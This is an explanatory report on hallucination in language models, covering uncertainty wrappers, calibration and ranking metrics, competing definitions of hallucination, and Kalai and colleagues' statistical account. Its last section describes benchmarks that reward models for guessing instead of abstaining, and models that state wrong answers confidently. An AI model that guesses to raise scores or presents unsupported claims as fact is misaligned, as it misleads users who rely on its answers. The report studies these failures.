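# Hallucination in language models as unreliable prediction, and whether it can be flagged from outside

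## What does an uncertainty wrapper add to a language model?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models on enormous collections of writing and sell access to them through chatbots and through APIs, the interfaces by which other software sends a prompt and receives an answer. Many of the answers are right. Some are hallucinations: plausible but false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact, in the same fluent prose as everything else it produces. An uncertainty wrapper is an external component that attaches an estimate of error to each answer and leaves the model itself unchanged. (The research institute Fraunhofer IESE uses the name, capitalised, for one specific framework; in lower case it covers any component of this sort.)

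### Probabilities of words

A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the prompt and the text so far it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A decoding procedure picks one, the program appends it to the text, and the computation runs again for the next position. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product, which Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, write as

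$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y^t \mid x, y^{<t}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y^t$ the token at position $t$ and $y^{<t}$ everything before it.

Greedy decoding, the simplest decoding procedure, always picks the most likely token. Most chatbots instead pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, and a setting called temperature raises or lowers the chance of picking less likely ones. If a model puts 0.6 on "1912" and 0.4 on "1913" as the year of some event, greedy decoding gives 1912 every time. Sampling at the unaltered probabilities gives 1913 in about four answers out of ten, so the same question can get a different answer each time it is asked.

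The product above is the probability of one exact wording, not the probability that the answer is true. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, point out that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" all answer the same question correctly, but each needs different predictions about the next word. If a model gives these wordings probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, no single string gets more than 0.5, although all the probability is on one claim. Length also distorts the figure. Twenty tokens at 0.9 each multiply out to about 0.12, even if the sentence is true. And a false sentence can have a high probability simply because people write it often.

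### What a user can see

At the lowest level of access, the user sends prompts and reads text. At the middle level, the user also sees the token probabilities, usually as logarithms ("log-probabilities" or "logprobs"). With full access, the user can also inspect the model's weights and its hidden states, the vectors of numbers that the network computes on the way to each token.

A model's hidden state determines its token probabilities, which determine how its answers spread over different meanings, but each step loses information, so the calculation cannot be run backwards. Liang and colleagues illustrate this with a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. On a mathematics question, its sampled answers agreed on a wrong result while its hidden state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty, which a reader of the text alone would have missed. But deeper access is not always better.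 In their other example, a question of opinion, comparing the meanings of the answers was more useful than examining the token probabilities, which were scattered over many phrasings of a single stance.

Papers disagree on what counts as black-box access to a language model. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026), a paper on watermarking, includes interfaces that return log-probabilities. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reserves the term for models that return only their final text, which is all that most people who pay for a leading model receive. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) already treated text-only access as the realistic case, and several of the newest models have moved further toward it.

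OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove the temperature and log-probability parameters from any request that uses reasoning (intermediate text that a model produces before its answer). GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always use reasoning, so their users get only text. The cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna can still run without reasoning. On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that log-probabilities had worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash but were missing from the newer models, and a reply confirmed that the 3.X models no longer return them. Anthropic's migration guide states that Claude Opus 5 rejects any request with a non-default temperature, and that the API omits the text of the model's reasoning unless the developer asks for a summary. A user can still ask Claude the same question ten times but cannot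 control how random the answers are.

Some providers still offer the middle level. *LLM-FACETS* (2026), a tool for auditors, lists OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI as providers of log-probabilities, though OpenAI's availability now depends on the model and the setting. *Echoes within the Reasoning* notes that commercial APIs often reveal only the top candidates at each position, commonly 20 or fewer. *LLM-FACETS* colours each token by its probability, from dark green at 0.8 and above to red below 0.2, so that an auditor can spot where a model is "guessing". The colours need some caution, because in the Paris example the first word of all three correct answers would be yellow or orange.

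### From a score to a decision

A wrapper takes the question and the model's answer, and may gather more evidence by sending further prompts to the same model or to another one. It outputs a confidence score from 0 to 1, which should be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. A rule then compares the score with a threshold and accepts the answer, shows it with a warning, or withholds it (which researchers call abstention) and passes the case to a person.

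In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model on the responses of seven language models to estimate whether a response is correct. It needs one pass over the text and no log-probabilities, weights or internal states from the model being checked. On new responses from the same seven models, it reached an AUROC (a measure of how well it ranks correct responses above incorrect ones) of 0.862. Hayes and colleagues report that it also transfers to thirteen models not used in its training.

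Lin and colleagues use "uncertainty" for the spread of all the answers a model might give to a question, and "confidence" for the score of one particular answer. For example, a model might usually answer "Olympia" when asked which city had Zeus as its patron god, and occasionally answer "Corinth". The spread is the same whichever answer the user receives, but the two answers deserve different scores. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, confidence was the more reliable indicator of whether a given response was correct. This suits a wrapper, because its user has to decide whether to trust the one answer they received.

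### Calibration, ranking and the cost of silence

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines it to mean that, for every value $c$, answers with confidence $c$ are right, on average, a share $c$ of the time. If 100 answers all have a score of 90% and 70 are right, the wrapper is overconfident by 20 percentage points. It would be underconfident if 97 were right.

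Expected calibration error combines these gaps into one number. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by score, finds the gap between the average score and the share of correct answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. If the example included another 100 answers scored at 60%, of which 55 were right, the two gaps would be 0.20 and 0.05. Because the bins are the same size, the expected calibration error would be the simple average, 0.125. The result depends somewhat on where the evaluator draws the bin boundaries, because overconfidence and underconfidence within the same bin cancel out.

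The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average squared difference between the wrapper's score and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. At a score of 0.9, a right answer contributes 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81, so the first 100 answers have a Brier score of (70 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.25. If the wrapper had given them all 0.7, the share that were right, the Brier score would fall to 0.21. Most of the error would remain because the wrapper would still give right and wrong answers the same score.

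Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. If two right answers score 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.3, the right answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The AUROC of 0.862 in *Pinocchio* means that the right answer scores higher in about 86 out of 100 such pairs.

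A wrapper can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. The table compares three hypothetical wrappers on the same 100 answers, 80 of which are correct. The calibration errors are calculated with ten equal-width bins.

| Wrapper | Expected calibration error | AUROC | Brier score | What a threshold can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 on every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.16 | accepts everything or nothing |
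| 0.99 on right answers, 0.98 on wrong ones | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.19 | removes all 20 errors |
| 0.95 on 60 answers (57 right), 0.575 on 40 (23 right) | 0 | 0.78 | 0.13 | removes 17 errors and withholds 23 right answers |

The first wrapper flags nothing. Its 80% is accurate for the batch as a whole but doesn't help the reader judge any single answer. The second separates true answers from false ones perfectly, but a reader who took its numbers literally would think a false answer was 98% likely to be true.

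The second fault is much easier to repair. With a calibration set, a collection of answers already marked right or wrong, an engineer can rescale the scores to match the observed frequencies. In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, Sun, Sun and Geng (2026) stress that an order-preserving rescaling cannot change the ranking or turn four distinct scores into five. Discrimination has to come from the evidence the wrapper collects. The repair also holds only for questions like those in the calibration set. Rudner and Toner warn that nothing guarantees calibration on inputs that differ meaningfully from those a system has already been exposed to.

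The third wrapper lowers risk by answering fewer questions. With a threshold of 0.9, it answers 60 questions out of 100 (60% coverage) and gets 3 of them wrong (5% risk). Lowering the threshold to 0.5 restores full coverage but brings the risk back to 20%. The best threshold depends on how much a mistake costs, and choosing it well requires calibrated scores. If a wrong answer costs ten times as much as a human check, accepting an answer is worthwhile only when its chance of error is below one in ten, which means a calibrated score above 0.9. If the wrapper reports 90% for answers that are right only 70% of the time, accepting one appears to cost no more than a check on average but actually costs three times as much.

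Setting a threshold also requires scores that vary. Sun and colleagues tested yes-or-no classification on 25 combinations of model and benchmark. They found that the confidence a model states in a single reply often ranked cases well but gave an operator only 1 to 13 levels at which to set the threshold. An operator who wants to accept the most confident 70% of cases may find no threshold that does so. At the extreme, GPT-5-nano gave nearly constant confidence on all three benchmarks, with accuracies between 62% and 66%, which resembles the first row of the table but without the perfect calibration.

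### Ambiguous questions and missing knowledge

Aleatoric uncertainty arises when the question leaves something open. Liu and colleagues give the example "What is the capital of this country?", which even a perfect model could not settle. Lin and colleagues give a subtler example. Someone asked in 2023 when the Philadelphia Eagles last won the Super Bowl could say 2017 or 2018, because the team won the 2017 season's final in February 2018. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, such as when the training data contained little or nothing about the subject. Better data or a document lookup can reduce it.

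The boundary moves with the information available. Name the country, and the first example turns into a question that a model either can or cannot answer. Liang and colleagues also set out the standard mathematical separation:

$$H[y \mid x] = \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)}\big[H[y \mid x, \theta]\big] + I[y; \theta \mid x].$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of spread, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, which vary across many possible versions of the model, all compatible with the same training data. The first term, the aleatoric part, is the spread of answers within a single version, averaged over the versions. The second term, the epistemic part, grows as the answers differ more between versions. Such a set of versions is hard to produce for a model of this size even with full access, and an API user has only one version and cannot see its parameters.

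From outside, most methods therefore measure total uncertainty. Lin and colleagues do this deliberately, arguing that the ranking still reflects missing knowledge as long as the questions are about equally open-ended. Questions from real users may not meet that condition. A wrapper that treats every spread of answers as a sign of error will flag the Super Bowl question, even though both answers are defensible. One technique in the survey by Liu and colleagues, which needs only text, generates several clarified versions of the question, collects answers to each, and measures how much the answers differ between versions. If the answers to each version are consistent, it makes sense to ask the user what they meant. If they still vary within a version, the model probably lacks the fact, and it is better to look it up or abstain.

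## When does a wrong answer count as a hallucination?

An engineer assembling a calibration set has to mark each answer right or wrong, and the mark depends on what the engineer compares the answer with. *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a case that looks simple. Illingworth asked Claude to summarise a research paper he had written with Kirsten Jack in 2018, and Claude replied that the paper proved poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper is a qualitative study of poetry workshops about environmental change, held with two community groups in Manchester and Bristol, and has nothing to do with memory. The summary also gave the wrong year, 2019.

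Almost everyone would call the 27% a hallucination, but they could give different reasons. It is a false claim about the paper. If Illingworth attached the paper to his request, the summary also departed from a document the model had as input. If the paper was in Claude's training data, the model got wrong something it had already processed; if not, it filled a gap in what it had learned. Each reason belongs to a different definition of hallucination, and less obvious cases count as hallucinations under some of these definitions but not others.

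### The world, the document and the training data

Early work on hallucination dealt with systems that summarise or translate, so there was always a source text to compare the output with. Several of the surveys that *HAD* (2025) reviews call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if it cannot be verified from the source. Another survey in that review sorts hallucinations by whether they conflict with the user's input, with text the model has already produced, or with facts. Chatbots often have no source text, and researchers later proposed distinguishing factuality, which means being correct about the world, from faithfulness to what the user supplied. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) traces this history.

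Suppose a user pastes in an article about the Sydney Harbour Bridge and asks for a summary. The bridge opened in 1932, but the article misprints the year as 1923.

| Year in the summary | Against the world | Against the article | Against the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1923 | false | faithful | probably conflicts |
| 1932 | true | unfaithful | probably agrees |
| 1930 | false | unfaithful | probably conflicts |

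Only 1930 fails every test. Whether 1923 is an error depends on what the person asking wants to know. It is the right answer if they want to know what the article claims, ideally with a note about the misprint, but they need 1932 if they are asking about the bridge itself. The last column has "probably" in it because nobody outside the company that trained the model can check.

In February 2025, Google's AI Overview, which places a generated summary above search results, cited an April Fool's satire about "microscopic bees powering computers" as fact. The summary was faithful to its source to the extent that it repeated what the page said, but the claim was still false. *New sources of inaccuracy?*, which recounts the episode, judges accuracy against the facts rather than the source text. It defines misinformation as any content that contradicts the best available evidence, and treats AI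 hallucinations as a distinct form of it because the system has no intent to deceive.

An answer can also be unfaithful because a source it cites doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, a test by researchers in Switzerland and Germany that checks for these two failures separately. On research questions, web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's rate of faulty references by about four fifths, from 38.6% to 7%, and its rate of unsupported content by about two thirds, from 83.9% to 29.5%. With search on, a reader who only confirmed that each source existed would have missed most of the unsupported claims.

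### A reference that users cannot consult

The benchmark *HalluLens* (2025) separates hallucination from factuality and judges one of its two categories of hallucination against the model's training data. As *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* describes the categories, a response is an intrinsic hallucination if the information provided with the prompt does not support it. It is an extrinsic hallucination if it is not supported by knowledge the model should have encountered during training.

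The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" have changed meaning. The summary of the bridge article might correctly add that the arch is made of steel, which the article never mentions. This addition is extrinsic under the older surveys' definitions, because it cannot be verified from the source, but intrinsic under the newer ones, because the supplied information does not support it. Rates of extrinsic hallucination reported in two papers can therefore measure different things.

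Comparing a wrong answer with the training data, as well as with the facts, helps a developer choose a fix. Suppose a model whose training text ended in June 2024 was asked that August who the British prime minister was. It would probably have answered Rishi Sunak, who had left office in July. That answer would be false but consistent with its training data, and a developer would fix it with newer data or a web search. If the model had instead named someone who never held the office, newer data might not help. A developer who counted both answers as the same kind of error would have trouble telling whether a change in training had worked.

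Applying the test, however, requires a copy of the training data, a way to find the relevant passages in it, and a rule for how much exposure is enough. A user with black-box access has none of these. Even *HalluLens* relies on a substitute in two of its three extrinsic tasks, one with short factual questions and one with long answers. It draws the questions from Wikipedia and assumes that any large model has trained on Wikipedia, which *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* calls a "documented approximation".

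The third task, NonExistentRefusal, uses questions about things that do not exist, which a model should decline to answer. An outsider could use this task, since no training data can support a factual claim about an invented animal or medicine. But it measures a model's general tendency to make things up, so it can't be used to judge a particular answer on a real subject. In Illingworth's case, the 27% is compatible with Claude's training data having held his whole paper, only the abstract, a few citations to it, or no trace of it.

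An outdated name for the prime minister and an invented one do similar damage to someone who has to act on the answer. This favours the broad definition from the previous section, which covers both. But that definition groups failures with different causes under one name, and a signal that detects one kind may miss another.

### Hallucination, confabulation or bullshit?

The term "hallucination" has critics. In *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) identify hallucination, confabulation and bullshit as the most common metaphors for chatbot errors. All three are borrowed from descriptions of human minds, and each suggests something about what causes the error.

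Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue for the term "bullshit" in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They take it from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, for whom a liar keeps track of the truth in order to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter does not care whether a statement is true. They argue that a language model's training makes it produce text that resembles human writing. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* says that "nothing about the process checks whether the text is true". Text produced without regard to truth is bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, even when it happens to be true. Hicks and colleagues call bullshit "hard" when the speaker intends to mislead people about what they are doing and "soft" when the speaker does not. They hold that chatbots produce at least the soft kind.

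One objection to the word "hallucination" is that it implies faulty perception. When Macbeth sees a dagger that isn't there, his normally reliable eyesight has failed. A language model perceives nothing, and it is working as usual when it produces a falsehood. The Decoder's *ChatGPT isn't hallucinating, it's spreading soft bullshit* reports worries that the metaphor therefore makes people overestimate the systems and suggests remedies for inaccuracy that may not exist.

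The premise that nothing checks the truth fits a bare next-word predictor better than a current product. Web search roughly halved Claude Opus 4.5's overall hallucination rate on HalluHard, from about 60% to about 30%, so its answers respond to evidence when it is available. Developers also reward models during training for answers that pass a check, especially in mathematics and programming. Hicks and colleagues could reply that a system can respond to evidence without caring about truth. That seems right, but then their claim is about motives and applies equally to every sentence, so it does little to help a user decide which answers to distrust. Hayes and colleagues built a detector that separates true from false responses to a useful degree using only the text, so the two must differ in some visible way even if the model is indifferent to truth.

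"Confabulation" comes from medicine, where it describes how patients with damaged memories fill the gaps with events that never happened and believe what they are saying. PsyPost's *Both humans and AI hallucinate but not in the same way* applies the word more widely, to the guesses that any brain makes from learned associations when it lacks knowledge. The word improves on the other two terms because it implies neither perception nor an attitude to the truth, and because it identifies missing knowledge as the cause. However, the same token-by-token computation produces both true and false answers, and Hicks and colleagues object that "confabulation" still treats the false ones as exceptions, as though the model filled gaps only then and otherwise remembered.

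*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published by Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues in *Nature* in 2024, uses "confabulation" in a narrower, technical sense for an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary. An arbitrary answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts off the random choice of tokens. In the paper's example, a model was asked about the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. Given identical instructions, it sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is not.

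Farquhar and colleagues distinguish arbitrary wrong answers from several other failures that look the same to a reader. A model may be consistently wrong because its training data contained a common misconception, produce a falsehood because training rewarded it for doing so, or make a systematic error of reasoning. They think grouping all of these together is unhelpful, and their detection method, which measures how much the meaning varies across repeated answers, targets only the arbitrary errors.

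This definition replaces a metaphor with a test of whether an answer is arbitrary and whether it is wrong. A single reply is not enough to establish either. A user can check whether the answer is arbitrary by repeating the question, but needs another source to check whether it is wrong.

### Truth and stability

In the sotorasib example, the reply "KRAS G12C" is true, so it is not a confabulation, but it came from the same arbitrary process as "KRAS G12D", and a doctor who received it would have been lucky. To decide which answers deserve trust, it makes more sense to assess the process than the single result, and to treat hallucination as unreliable prediction. On this view, every answer is a prediction, and its reliability is how often the model would be right if it answered the same question repeatedly.

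Let $\pi$ be the probability that a model's answer to a particular question is right, over repeated draws, and let $s$ be the share of draws that give the most common meaning. If only one answer is correct, then

$$\pi \le s,$$

because the correct meaning cannot be more common than the most common one. A model that gives its favourite answer 40% of the time is therefore right at most 40% of the time. High agreement carries no such guarantee. If $s$ is 0.98, then $\pi$ is 0.98 when the favourite answer is correct and at most 0.02 when it is wrong.

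The table sorts answers by truth and by stability, with one example question in each cell. The cases are hypothetical, except for the sotorasib question.

| | Stable: nearly every draw agrees | Unstable: the answer changes between draws |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | "What is the capital of France?" Paris, every time. | "Which mutation does sotorasib target?" KRAS G12C on this draw, G12D on another. |
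| **False** | "Did Einstein fail mathematics at school?" Yes, every time. | "When was this little-known town councillor born?" A different wrong date each time. |

The view handles the right-hand column well. It counts both the lucky guess about sotorasib and the invented birthdays as unreliable, and a warning on both would be justified even though the guess is correct. It also explains why a model need not switch from recalling to inventing at any particular moment, because the probability of being right can take any value between 0 and 1. A model may get one obscure date right in nine draws out of ten and another in one out of ten.

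It also explains why reducing randomness does not eliminate hallucination. Under greedy decoding, the model that alternated between 1912 and 1913 gives only 1912. Its answers move to the left-hand column of the table, but no more of them are true. A test of stability therefore has to leave some randomness in the sampling or vary the wording of the question.

The Einstein cell is harder for the view, because whether the answer is reliable depends on what the model is predicting. "Yes" may be a very good prediction of what people write, since the story is popular, but it is false on every draw. So reliability has to mean how often the answer is right, and by that standard the misconception is the least reliable answer in the table, with $\pi$ close to zero. Yet a user who repeats the question gets the same answer over and over, just as with Paris. Unreliable prediction describes all false answers,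 but instability, the symptom a user can observe most easily, is missing when the model is most consistently wrong.

The view also takes little account of whether a source supports the answer. In the bridge example, a summary that replaces the article's 1923 with 1932 is factually correct, and would probably be correct on every draw, but it misreports the article. The arithmetic also fails when a question has several good answers, as with the year of the Eagles' Super Bowl win. A model could be right on every draw even though no single answer has a majority.

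A long reply rarely fits in one cell. The summary of Illingworth's paper contained at least two false claims, the year and the percentage, and either might have been stable while the other varied. The claims also differ in how much they matter. *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), an experiment with 560 participants, distinguishes minor from major hallucinations, and on any such scale a publication date that is off by one year would rank well below an invented finding. A probability of error doesn't reflect that difference, so the threshold has to be set according to how serious a mistake would be.

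### What a reader can observe

A user with black-box access can read an answer, see how much it varies when the question is repeated, note any stated confidence, and check the answer against an independent source.

The text is the easiest of these to observe, and people rely on it heavily. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, surveys the strategies that readers use to judge more familiar sources and concludes that chatbots present a new kind of challenge. For example, a person who gives an articulate, well-organised explanation often knows the subject, but a language model writes equally well about subjects that its training data barely covered. Illingworth noticed that the false summary had the confident tone of an abstract, and that a figure like 27% made the sentence seem checked. He caught the error because he had written the paper.

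Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* reports a 2026 experiment by communication scientists in which users rated an eloquent AI system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers. A high rating therefore did not indicate that the answers were correct. Users may have missed the errors, or they may have noticed some and let the pleasant style make up for them.

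*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports a second study with a similar result. Maggie Liao of the University of Georgia and S. Shyam Sundar of Penn State found that people were more likely to trust a chatbot the more conversational it was. Conversational delivery weakened people's usual suspicion that machines lack intuition and judgement, even when the information was, in the researchers' words, "ridiculously wrong". They also found that verification tools can make users more sceptical. But users also need to tell true answers from false ones, and doubting every answer a little more does not make them better at that.

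Human readers can't reliably tell from an answer's tone whether it is wrong, but the text can still contain useful evidence. A reply that contradicts itself must be wrong somewhere, and a reader can see that without checking another source. A trained detector may also pick up patterns that people miss.

Asking the question several times and checking whether the answer varies separates the two columns of the truth-and-stability table, but it does not separate the true row from the false one. The model's stated confidence might, if it were low for the Einstein answer and high for Paris. But the same model generates that confidence, so it may reflect the same misconception as the answer.

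An independent check is the only one of the four that compares the answer with something other than the model's own output. Its value depends on how independent it is. *Catch Me if You Search* compared fixed search results that came with the model's answer against searches that participants ran themselves, and participants chose where to look only in the second case. Illingworth asks for the original source every time, which he says takes about two minutes. Judging by the HalluHard figures, he then has to read the source as well as confirm that it exists. Two minutes is manageable for one important claim, but at that rate the forty claims in a long report would take about 80 minutes, so wrappers extract as much information as possible from the text, its variation and the stated confidence before calling on a person.

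## Why does a model trained to predict text state falsehoods?

Developers train a language model in two main stages. Pretraining fits the model to a large body of text, so that it predicts each next token as well as it can. Post-training turns this base model into an assistant, using example conversations and rewards for answers that people or automatic checks approve of. Adam Tauman Kalai and his co-authors have built up the most developed statistical explanation of hallucination over several papers. In their account, pretraining leads a model to fill gaps in its knowledge with plausible details. Post-training could correct this, but most of the tests that developers use to compare models reward guessing.

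### Facts that follow no rule

A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling has patterns, but no pattern reveals a stranger's birthday. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, call such facts arbitrary, giving the example of a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard predicts well when it suggests "sandwich" after "tuna", but a program that writes whole sentences of this kind will produce mostly false ones, because far more lunches could have happened than did.

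Kalai and Vempala use the Good–Turing estimate to work out how often a well-trained model should do this. The estimate goes back to Alan Turing, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. It divides the number of facts seen exactly once by the number of observations to estimate the chance that the next observation will be new. Suppose a training corpus states people's birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of those statements are the only one about that person. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the rest of the corpus doesn't give that person's birthday. The next birthday statement from the same source therefore has about a 20% chance of being about someone whose birthday isn't in the corpus.

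When a person's birthday is missing from the training text, the model has no information favoring any of the 365 possible dates. Its best prediction gives each date equal probability, so a date sampled from it is wrong 364 times out of 365. If people ask about birthdays in the same proportions as the training text mentions them, the model gives a wrong date for 0.20 × 364/365, or just under 20%, of the questions.

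The number of birthdays the model saw only once matters because it indicates how many it never saw. The model may have memorised all the ones it saw once. Capital cities appear many times in any large corpus, so the estimated number of unseen ones is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

Kalai and Vempala's formal result holds with at least 99% probability:

$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

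Here $\widehat{MF}$ is the Good–Turing estimate and $n$ is the number of training documents. A model is calibrated in this sense if the statements it generates with probability $z$ have, on average, probability $z$ in real text. The proof assumes that the documents are independent samples from an unchanging world, that each contains at most one fact, that every fact in them is true, and that no unseen fact is much likelier than the others. Kalai and Vempala also construct a nearly calibrated model that hallucinates no more often than $\widehat{MF}$, so the bound could not be much higher.

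The factor of 300 makes this version of the bound useless for birthdays. Each true date has 364 false ones, so the third term is 300/364, or 0.82, far more than 0.20. The bound is useful for facts like the lunches, where false combinations vastly outnumber true ones. A later theorem also covers birthdays.

### From writing a statement to judging one

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives hallucination from the simpler task of deciding whether a given statement is valid. A peer-reviewed version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

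They divide a finite set of plausible texts into valid texts $\mathcal{V}$ and errors $\mathcal{E}$. The training text follows a distribution $p$ that contains no errors, and the model is a distribution $\hat p$ fitted to that text. The model's error rate, $\text{err}$, is the probability that it generates a text in $\mathcal{E}$.

Next comes an imaginary exam. Half of its items are texts drawn from $p$, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random from $\mathcal{E}$. The model's own probabilities serve as the examinee: a text counts as "valid" if $\hat p(x)$ is greater than $1/|\mathcal{E}|$ and as an "error" otherwise. The share of items it misjudges is $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". The theorem is

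$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

The last symbol, $\delta$, measures miscalibration at the threshold $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. It is the gap between the share of the model's output above that threshold and the share of the training text above it.

The proof treats the two kinds of exam mistake separately. An error that scores above the threshold has a weight of $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ in the exam, but the model generates it with probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so it adds at least twice as much to $\text{err}$ as to the exam's error rate. If valid texts score below the threshold, a small $\delta$ means that the model still generates low-scoring texts about as often as they appear in the training text. Valid texts can account for only a little of that output, because there are at most $|\mathcal{V}|$ of them and each has a probability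 of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so the rest must be errors.

In the birthday example, suppose the model classifies every item correctly except the true statements about people it never saw. Those make up 20% of the valid half of the exam, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 0.10, and doubling it gives the original 20%.

Kalai and colleagues also prove a version for questions with arbitrary answers, in which "I don't know" counts as valid. With at least 99% probability,

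$$\text{err} + \delta \ge \text{sr} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \frac{2}{m}.$$

The singleton rate $\text{sr}$ is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples $N$. The smallest number of possible wrong answers for any question is $m$. With 100 million examples and 364 wrong dates per person, the two fractions add up to about 0.02, so a singleton rate of 20% implies an error rate of at least 18% minus $\delta$. With only a million examples, this lower bound drops below 8%.

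Assuming that the training text contains no falsehoods makes the result stronger, because a model that does badly on perfect data should do no better on real text, which does contain them. Treating every response as either valid or an error is more of a simplification, since a biography with one wrong date counts the same as a complete fabrication. The version with questions also assumes that the training data consists of dialogues with the same mix of questions that users will ask. Kalai and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic, though they expect even more errors when it fails. The most important assumption is that $\delta$ is small. They defend it for base models by arguing that if $\delta$ were not close to zero, scaling all the above-threshold probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions, and pretraining would normally make that improvement.

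Errors also have causes other than missing facts. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", the model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, though there is only one. The question contained the answer, but the model receives text as tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out in its reasoning, counts reliably. Models also repeat misconceptions from their training text, although post-training removes some of these.

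The singleton account doesn't explain invented references well. Authors, publishers and indexes all advertise published work, so a typical article should appear in the training text several times. Yet made-up citations are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala suspect that models lack the capacity to store such a vast number of titles along with everything else. This is plausible, but their theorem doesn't establish it.

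The *Nature* version reports that later experiments largely confirm the relationship between hallucination, singletons and calibration. However, users of a commercial model cannot count the singletons because they cannot see the training text.

### Exams that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know". Whether it pays to do so depends on how the developer scores the answers.

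Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Even guessing a person's birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues (2025) examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

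Now let a wrong answer cost $L$ points. Answering earns

$$c - L(1 - c)$$

on average, which is above zero only if $c > L/(1+L)$. To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence $t$, the examiner sets $L/(1+L)$ equal to $t$ and solves for the penalty:

$$L = \frac{t}{1 - t}.$$

A threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 requires 3, and 0.9 requires 9. (The 2025 paper misprints the 3 as a 2.) Kalai and colleagues propose adding this rule to existing benchmarks and stating it in each question, so that a model can adjust to the penalty.

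OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the paper, compares two of the company's small models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The last three columns below show the published results rescored with different penalties, in points per 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
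| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |

o4-mini is two percentage points more accurate than the other model but gives almost three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of 0.05 points per wrong answer would reverse their ranking. However, neither model was told of any penalty, and with a penalty of 1 point or more, both score lower than a program that answers nothing.

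The *Nature* paper tests whether stating the rule changes which methods look worthwhile. Kalai and colleagues gave all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They then added a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers are inconsistent. This reduced errors for all four models, but a team competing on an accuracy leaderboard would drop it because it also reduced accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 36% for Grok 4.

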